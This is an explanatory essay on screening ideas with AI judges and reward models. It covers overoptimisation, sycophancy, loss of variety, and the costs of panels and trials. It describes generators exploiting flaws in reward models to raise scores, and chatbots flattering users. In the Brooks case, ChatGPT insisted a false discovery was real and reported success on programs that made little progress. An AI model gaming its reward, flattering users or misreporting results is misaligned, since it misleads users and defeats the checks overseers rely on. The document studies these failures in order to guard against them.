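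Part of that score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of it is real. When both averages are 0, it becomes:

average true value = score × V / (V + E)

V is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the true values, and E is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the top idea is worth half its score, or 2.3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the top idea scores about 10.3 but is worth only a tenth of that, about 1.0.

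| | Error of 1 | Error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the top idea | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Its average true value | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on two random ideas | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the judge's own top two | about 58% | about 53% |

The first judge picks the better of two random ideas three-quarters of the time, but only slightly more than half the time when choosing between its own two top-ranked ideas. This is because those two are usually close in value, while the judge's errors are no smaller. The second judge gives its top-ranked idea a much higher score than the first judge gives its own, yet the second judge's pick from 1,000 ideas is only about as valuable as the first judge's pick from eight or nine.

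Choosing the top idea is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0, but it is a mistake to treat the idea's score as its true value. A warning sign is that the chosen ideas score much lower when somebody judges them again. The two rounds of ratings for the students' product ideas had a correlation of 0.53, so an idea that scored 20 points above average should score only about 11 points above average with new raters.

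The remedy is to add a second judge and average the two scores for each idea. If the judges' errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring idea's value rises on average from 2.3 to 2.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 2.35. Asking a similar model the same question therefore helps little.

### Overoptimisation

Nobody wrote the ideas in the example above to please the judge. Suppose the railway company's reward model gives extra points to any suggestion containing the words "for elderly passengers". In a fixed set of suggestions, a few will gain points by chance. But if the company trains a generator to raise its score, the generator will learn to add the phrase to every suggestion, even where it is irrelevant, such as in a plan to repaint the trains. This is called *overoptimisation*, where the score keeps rising while true value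 stalls or falls.

Independent bell-curve errors can't produce such a fall. Under the formula above, a higher score always means a higher average value, no matter how selective anyone is. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so their judges must have made errors of another kind.

Measuring true value would have required a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. Its preferences served as labels for training smaller reward models, the proxies. The team then improved a language model's answers according to a proxy, either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score ("best-of-n") or by training the generator. They measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's with a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n it is:

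KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of KL, the true gain followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

training: gain = d × (α − β × ln(d))

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.90, the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. Past about 1,400 answers, adding more reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

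These models are old, and a model also stood in for the humans. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found similar curves for methods that train a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that when one known flaw is removed, the generator can still exploit others.

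In the most recent test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain a proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

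Their theory also indicates how strongly to optimize for a proxy. The KL divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies choosing from at most about twice as many candidates. A company with a few hundred labelled pairs has no good reason to use its judge to pick one idea from a million.

Judges of ideas have flaws that a generator could exploit. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) tested three automatic scorers on unusual uses for everyday objects. All three preferred machine-written ideas to human ones, but the preference reversed once the researchers controlled for how much detail the ideas included. A generator trained with such a scorer could raise its score by describing the same unoriginal use of a brick in more detail.

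### Catching it and slowing it down

The clearest warning sign of overoptimisation is a widening gap between the judge's scores and the results of a *hidden test*, a measure that plays no part in training or selection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large reward model was the hidden test, and the proxies' scores alone gave no sign that anything was wrong. The railway company could ask 50 passengers to rate a few of the generator's suggestions after each round of training, and stop when their ratings level off. But if the company starts using those ratings to choose between generators, the test is no longer hidden, and it will need new passengers.

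New human labels also help. Gao and colleagues found that using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the true score, while going through the same comparisons four times did not. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger reward models also held up better. A penalty for moving too far from the original model was less useful, because it only had the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

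Another remedy is to use several judges and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

adjusted score = average score − λ × standard deviation of the judges' scores

λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three judges give one idea 9, 9 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 7. The first has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.3. When λ is 1, the second scores higher after the penalty, 5.9 against 4.2. An idea that exploits a flaw in two of the judges loses much of its advantage if the third doesn't share the flaw.

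Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of reward models or cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation, though according to the title of one, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. The judges also have to differ in ways that affect their scores, because three reward models trained on the same labels will probably all score the phrase about elderly passengers highly. A better panel might combine a model, a few passengers and an engineer who knows what a change would cost.

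### Flattery

Someone who shows a chatbot their own idea hopes to hear that it is good, and also judges the reply. A developer who rewards replies that users like may therefore get a model that praises poor ideas. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise *sycophancy*.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger.

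The update had done well in automatic tests, and users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether users were pleased. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour stop a release even when test results look good.

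Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT on 6 May to explain the number pi. ChatGPT called his vague remark about physics "incredibly insightful". Over three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT always replied that the discovery was real. It wrote programs to test the formula and reported success even when they made little progress. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and the programs and was not persuaded.

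Brooks eventually described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude models excerpts from the middle of his ChatGPT conversation, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Brooks was suing OpenAI.

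*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Because the study selected people who reported harm, this figure doesn't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured it in a wider range of conversations, using this definition:

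excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or 0 if that is negative)

The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the ability expected of that user. A five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more praise than an engineer who does. Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer versions of these models may differ.

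The rate of excess praise depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excess praise in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions and 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning questions, where GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found "a poetic, contemplative quality" in the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Most proposals for a business, a charity or a town square are closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, because there is no answer key to check them against.

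Human raters are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences used in AI research. In the Chatbot Arena set, the preferred response agreed more with the user in 28.4% of pairs and less in 19.8%. In the Community Alignment set, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Raters often favoured agreement where the user was right, as they should. For false moral claims, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who the raters are and what they are asked to do therefore matter a good deal.

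Automatic judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge reward agreement, then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed them. Wrongful agreement was 3 percentage points higher with judges that emphasised these values than with judges that suppressed them. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising wrongful agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

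A user can check for flattery by presenting the same idea twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's. If the verdict changes, it depends on something other than the idea. To avoid this, the user can ask in a new conversation, with memory and personal profiles switched off, and have the model compare the idea with alternatives without revealing whose they are. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) supports the last step. In its tests, models accepted a conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's objection than when they saw both answers side by side. Casually worded objections that contained almost no argument still swayed them.

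Developers can use hidden tests made of bad ideas. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition theorems to make them false but plausible, then asked models to prove them. The remedies it tested made models less likely to "prove" a false theorem, but none eliminated the behaviour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which uses research papers to create new false statements every month. A model gets no points for claiming a proof and three for pointing out that the statement is false. The monthly updates make it harder to train a model on the test.

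A general language model detects flattery poorly. Given one response with excess praise and one without, GPT-5.4 as a judge ranked them correctly 70% of the time, compared with 92% for Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure. Their labels for excess praise are debatable, because two experienced teachers agreed with them only moderately.

### Loss of variety

Scoring ideas one at a time hides repetition, as it did with GPT-4's product ideas. If the railway's judge scores seat-finding apps highly, they may make up 14 of its top 20 suggestions. Training makes this worse, because if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers slightly higher, the generator can raise its score by always giving that one.

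In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 70 language models answered open-ended requests. They asked 25 of these models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two models from the same company once produced exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

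They also collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed, or when the answers were about equally good. A generator should keep several options in these cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a subject and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data, even with a method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real,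 but smaller than it first appeared.

Newer models still favoured the river, which appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. Nobody knows whether people would use it less often. The metaphor is ancient, so they might not. When the team tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

There is some evidence that AI suggestions make people's work more alike. *The Novelty Problem* describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and enjoyable, but the stories were also more like one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none could have noticed the loss of variety by looking only at their own work.

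To notice it, someone has to look at the whole set. One useful measure is the *effective number* of ideas:

effective number = exp(−(p₁ × ln(p₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂) + …))

Each p is the share of proposals that express one idea. Twenty different suggestions have an effective number of 20. Fourteen seat-finding apps and six other suggestions have an effective number of about 3. If the effective number falls as the scores rise, the judge is narrowing the search.

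Rewording the request helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for metaphors on 15 models, such as telling the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers had no clear idea. Some of the added variety may have been only in the wording.

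A more direct remedy is to group proposals that share an idea and keep only the best from each group. The railway's list would then have one seat-finding app and room for 13 other suggestions. Grouping can't add ideas that the generator never produced. A second generator may not add any either, since Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models often produce the same ideas.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar

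A varied set of ideas is of little use if the judge then removes the unusual ones. A judge trained on past choices has seen few ideas unlike those people chose before, and its average accuracy depends little on how well it judges them. If one test pair in 50 contained a new kind of work that went on to succeed, a judge like the one Tong and colleagues trained on citations could get every such pair wrong and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

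Retraining can make the bias permanent. If the railway tries only the suggestions its judge approves, its new records will contain no results for the others, so retraining on those records won't reveal whether a rejected suggestion would have worked. A penalty for disagreement protects against exploited flaws, but it adds to the problem by removing some of the most original proposals, because people disagree more about novel ideas.

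One warning sign is that the approved ideas resemble earlier successes more closely each year. Another is that an idea the judge ranked low succeeds, as the longer headlines for Bing's ads did.

The remedy is to reserve some places for low-scoring ideas chosen at random. Suppose the railway rejects 2,900 of its 3,000 suggestions, tries 50 of the rejected ones at random, and finds that two of them help passengers. That suggests it rejected about 116 good ideas, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 14 to 400. Random trials give an unbiased estimate of what the judge misses, and their results can be used to train a new judge. The case for them rests more on the statistics of random sampling than on experiments with idea judges.

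The drawback is that most of the reserved places go to ideas that don't work. The railway can make this less of a problem by trying each idea at a single station for a month. A hospital can't do the same with treatments its safety reviewers have turned down. It could instead reserve places for proposals that passed the safety review but scored badly on expected benefit.

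## Combining the steps: an example with numbers

Suppose a housing association wants ideas for cutting its tenants' heating bills next winter. It counts an idea as valuable if tenants save more than the idea costs, compared with carrying on as they are, and no home gets colder or damper. A generator writes 10,000 ideas, of which 1%, or 100, are valuable. (The association and all its figures are an invented illustration.)

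A model judge reads all the ideas, at $0.10 each. A panel of tenants and heating engineers reads the ideas the judge approves, at $50 each. The association then tries the panel's choices in a few flats for a month, at $2,000 each.

| Stage | Ideas going in | Cost | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 10,000 | $1,000 | 80% | 20% | 80 good, 1,980 bad |
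| Panel | 2,060 | $103,000 | 75% | 15% | 60 good, 297 bad |
| Trial | 357 | $714,000 | 95% | 2% | 57 good, 6 bad |

The whole process costs $818,000, or about $14,400 for each good idea found. If the association tried all 10,000 ideas, it would find 95 good ones for $20 million, or about $210,000 each. If it spent the $818,000 trying ideas picked at random, it would find about four good ones.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe drug development with the same arithmetic, using odds:

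odds after a stage = odds before it × (share of good ideas kept / share of bad ideas kept)

The association starts with 1 good idea for every 99 bad ones. The judge multiplies these odds by 4, the panel by 5 and the trial by 47.5, which gives 9.6 good ideas for every bad one. The trial improves the odds the most, but the two earlier stages make it affordable. Without the judge, the panel would have to read every idea, and the total cost would rise to $3.6 million.

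The average cost of $14,400 does not account for the good ideas that the panel rejects. There are 20 of these, and 19 would have passed the trial. The association could recover those 19 by dropping the panel, but the extra trials would cost $3.3 million, or about $174,000 for each additional good idea. The decision to keep the panel therefore depends on whether a good idea is worth more than that.

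A real judge may do worse than this one. Xu and colleagues trained a screening model that kept 82% of the best proposals but also nearly half of the rest. With a judge like that, each good idea would cost the association about $31,000, still far less than trying everything.

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real process of this kind. The system generated about 5,000 ideas for improving three AI methods, and a language model scored them. The system selected about 1,100 to try, and 21 of them beat the best published method. This took 20,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and the team estimates that trying every idea would have taken over 100,000. When the team tried 100 random ideas for each task, practically none worked. At the success rate of the selected ideas, about six of those 300 would have worked.

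### A shared blind spot

The figures in the table are correct only if the panel's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Suppose instead that 990 of the bad ideas save heat by blocking ventilation, which causes mould, and that the judge and the panel both miss this and approve all 990. The judge still approves 20% of all the bad ideas and the panel 15%, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem. But 1,045 bad ideas now reach the trial instead of 297, and the cost per good idea rises to about $40,600.

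A shared blind spot for good ideas is harder to notice. Suppose 20 of the 100 good ideas involve running the boiler at a lower temperature for longer, which can save gas but sounds wasteful, and the judge and the panel both reject all 20. If each still approves the same share of good ideas overall, the judge approves the other 80 and the panel approves 75 of those, up from 60. The cost per good idea falls to about $11,900. The association's figures would improve, although it would never find an idea of this kind.

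People and models don't always make the same mistakes. Gong and colleagues compared a pair of their trained models with the majority vote of journal editors on 89 research pitches. The models named the wrong journal tier for 33 pitches and the editors for 52. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 19, and both were wrong on 20. This is encouraging for a process that combines the two, but a comparison scored by journal tier can't reveal a kind of work that journals undervalue.

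Adding more models is a weaker safeguard. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three people a product-design task. Some teams could use a language model while collecting ideas, and others only afterwards, when they were meant to select and develop them. Expert raters scored the late group's proposals 0.62 standard deviations lower for creativity. Ratings from ten leading language models reflected the benefit of AI but not the harm of getting it late. If the experts were right, agreement among the models did not protect against this error.

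The late group also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in quality. Huang and colleagues argue that because teams have little time left, they keep late ideas without comparing them with earlier ones. The housing association should therefore put an idea that arrives in the last week through the same stages as the others.

### Fewer good ideas, or one very good one

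If only 10 of the 10,000 ideas are good, the process costs about $713,000 and finds roughly six of them, at $125,000 each. About as many bad ideas pass the trial as good ones. Repeating the trial on these dozen ideas would cost about $23,000 and remove nearly all the bad ones, if they passed by luck and not because of a fault in the trial.

Generating 100,000 ideas would bring the number of good finds back to 57, but each would still cost $125,000. A judge that approved 10% of the bad ideas instead of 20% would cut that cost to about $64,000. Similarly, Scannell and Bosley found in simulations of drug development that raising the correlation between a test and the final outcome by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. The cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools became much faster, and they suggest that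 one reason is that tests became worse at predicting results in patients.

So far, every good idea has counted the same. Suppose each is worth $50,000 to the tenants after the cost of carrying it out. The table compares that case with one in which a single idea of the 100 is worth $20 million. It shows the average net benefit after the costs of screening and trials.

| Process | Cost | All worth $50,000 | One worth $20 million |
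|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, panel and trial | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $13.4 million |
| Judge and trial | $4.1 million | −$0.3 million | $14.8 million |
| Trial only | $20.0 million | −$15.3 million | $3.7 million |

The panel is clearly worth having when the ideas are equal, but when one idea is exceptional, the association does better without the panel, which has a one-in-four chance of rejecting that idea. The case against the panel is stronger if the exceptional idea is also odd. If the judge and the panel each have only a 40% chance of approving it, the net benefit averages $7.2 million without the panel and $5.0 million with it.

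Smaller trials are another way to avoid missing a rare idea. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result that a website testing changes on its users should divide them among many small tests when a few changes have very large effects. Small tests give noisier results, but very large effects still show up. For experiments at Netflix, Sudijono and colleagues found that many small tests were best even without such rare changes, as long as each extra test cost little.

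### Deciding whether to run a trial

The association should run a trial if:

p × B + L > C

Here p is the probability that the idea is valuable, B is its benefit after the cost of carrying it out, C is the cost of the trial, and L is the value of what the association would learn for its other decisions. If B is $50,000, C is $2,000 and L is zero, an idea is worth trying only if p is above 4%. The probability that an idea is valuable is 1% before screening, 3.9% once the judge has approved it, and 16.8% once the panel has approved it too, so only ideas that both have approved are worth trying.

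L can matter more than the idea itself. Suppose 40 ideas depend on tenants adjusting their own thermostats, and there is a one-in-four chance that the first trial shows tenants won't do this. The association would then save the $78,000 that the other 39 trials would cost, so L is a quarter of that, or $19,500. The first trial is therefore worth running even if the idea it tests is almost sure to fail.

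DeepScientist chose its experiments with a rough version of this rule:

score = w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration value

A language model estimated all three qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. The weights w₁ and w₂ favour ideas that already look good, and κ sets how much the system favours ideas with uncertain outcomes.

A trial can be worth running even if the idea would lose money on average. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 90% chance of losing $10,000. Carrying it out untested would lose $4,000 on average. But with a perfectly accurate trial, the association would go ahead only when the idea works, for an average gain of $5,000, or $3,000 after paying for the trial.

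The same reasoning determines how strong a result has to be before anyone acts on it. Many companies adopt a change only if a useless one would do as well by chance less than 5% of the time. Sudijono and colleagues calculated that this standard could lose nearly 80% of the possible gains in a program like Netflix's if changes cost nothing to make. The 5% standard was right only when a change took several engineers about a year to carry out.

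### Calibration and referral to people

If the judge gives each idea a probability of being valuable, the association can use people only where they make a difference. With the costs and error rates above, and ignoring the few bad ideas that pass the trial, the average net benefit of each choice is:

try the idea at once: 47,500 × p − 2,000

ask the panel first: 34,425 × p − 350

reject the idea: 0

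The $350 is the panel's $50 fee plus $300, which is 15% of the $2,000 trial cost because the panel would wrongly send 15% of bad ideas to trial. Setting the formulas equal gives the cut-offs in the first row below. The second row gives the cut-offs for a larger benefit.

| Benefit of a good idea | Reject | Ask the panel | Try at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 12.6% | Above 12.6% |
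| $500,000 | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1.4% | Above 1.4% |

These cut-offs work only if the judge is calibrated. If only 3% of the ideas it rates at 15% are valuable, the association will skip the panel and lose $575 per idea on average, whereas asking the panel first would have gained $683. The association can use past trials to correct the judge's ratings. If 200 ideas rated at 15% went to trial and six proved valuable, it should treat a rating of 15% as 3%.

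The correction needs regular checks. When Gong and colleagues tested a model trained on older articles, it labeled about 50% too many recent articles "exceptional", apparently because journals had become more selective. Old corrections would also become useless if the generator learned to get high scores from the judge.

Passing a case to a person doesn't guarantee a better answer. The journal editors in the same study were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, although confidence was a useful guide in the debate experiment described earlier. It seems safer to collect each panel member's score separately than to let the most confident member decide.

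Some ideas should go to a person whatever their probability. Blocking a vent near a gas boiler can kill someone, so a gas engineer should check any such idea before a trial. The association should also send a person any idea unlike those it has tried, because it has no past results from similar ideas to check the judge's probability against.

### Records and rejected ideas

For each idea, the association should record:

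- the exact text that the judge read, and which versions of the generator, judge and prompt it used
- the judge's probability, and each panel member's score and reasons
- the cost and result of any trial, and whether the trial really tested the idea
- tenants' bills and the dampness of their homes a year later
- the chance that the idea had of being picked for an audit

Because of the third item, a failure caused by a badly fitted thermostat doesn't count as evidence that thermostats don't work. Experts examined 300 of DeepScientist's failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped early because of errors in carrying out the idea.

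The last item concerns ideas that the judge or the panel turned down. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that runs its own experiments. To save money, its researchers picked 50 promising ideas by hand and tested only those. They didn't audit the rest, and they explain that they therefore can't say what share of all the system's ideas would have led to discoveries.

In the original example, the judge and the panel reject 9,643 ideas, of which 40 are good. Suppose the association tries 30 randomly chosen rejected ideas from every batch of 10,000. This adds $60,000, or about 7%, to the cost. After ten batches, it has tried 300 rejected ideas and can expect to find about one good idea. About six bad ideas will also pass, because the trial passes 2% of bad ideas, so the association has to repeat the trial on every idea that passes. If one rejected idea in 50 were good, five or six of the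 300 would pass both times.

An audit of this size can reveal a large blind spot but can't measure a small one. The same is true of DeepScientist's 300 random trials. Even if none of them succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, about 50 of the 5,000 ideas would succeed, more than twice as many as the system found.

The association can try more of the rejected ideas it has doubts about, such as those just below the cut-off, if it adjusts its count for each idea's chance of being picked. A success that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as about 100 successes among the rejected ideas. The chosen ideas should go straight to trial after any safety check, because a panel with the same blind spot as the judge would reject them again. If several of the confirmed successes involve running the boiler at a lower temperature, the association can next try other rejected ideas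 that do the same.
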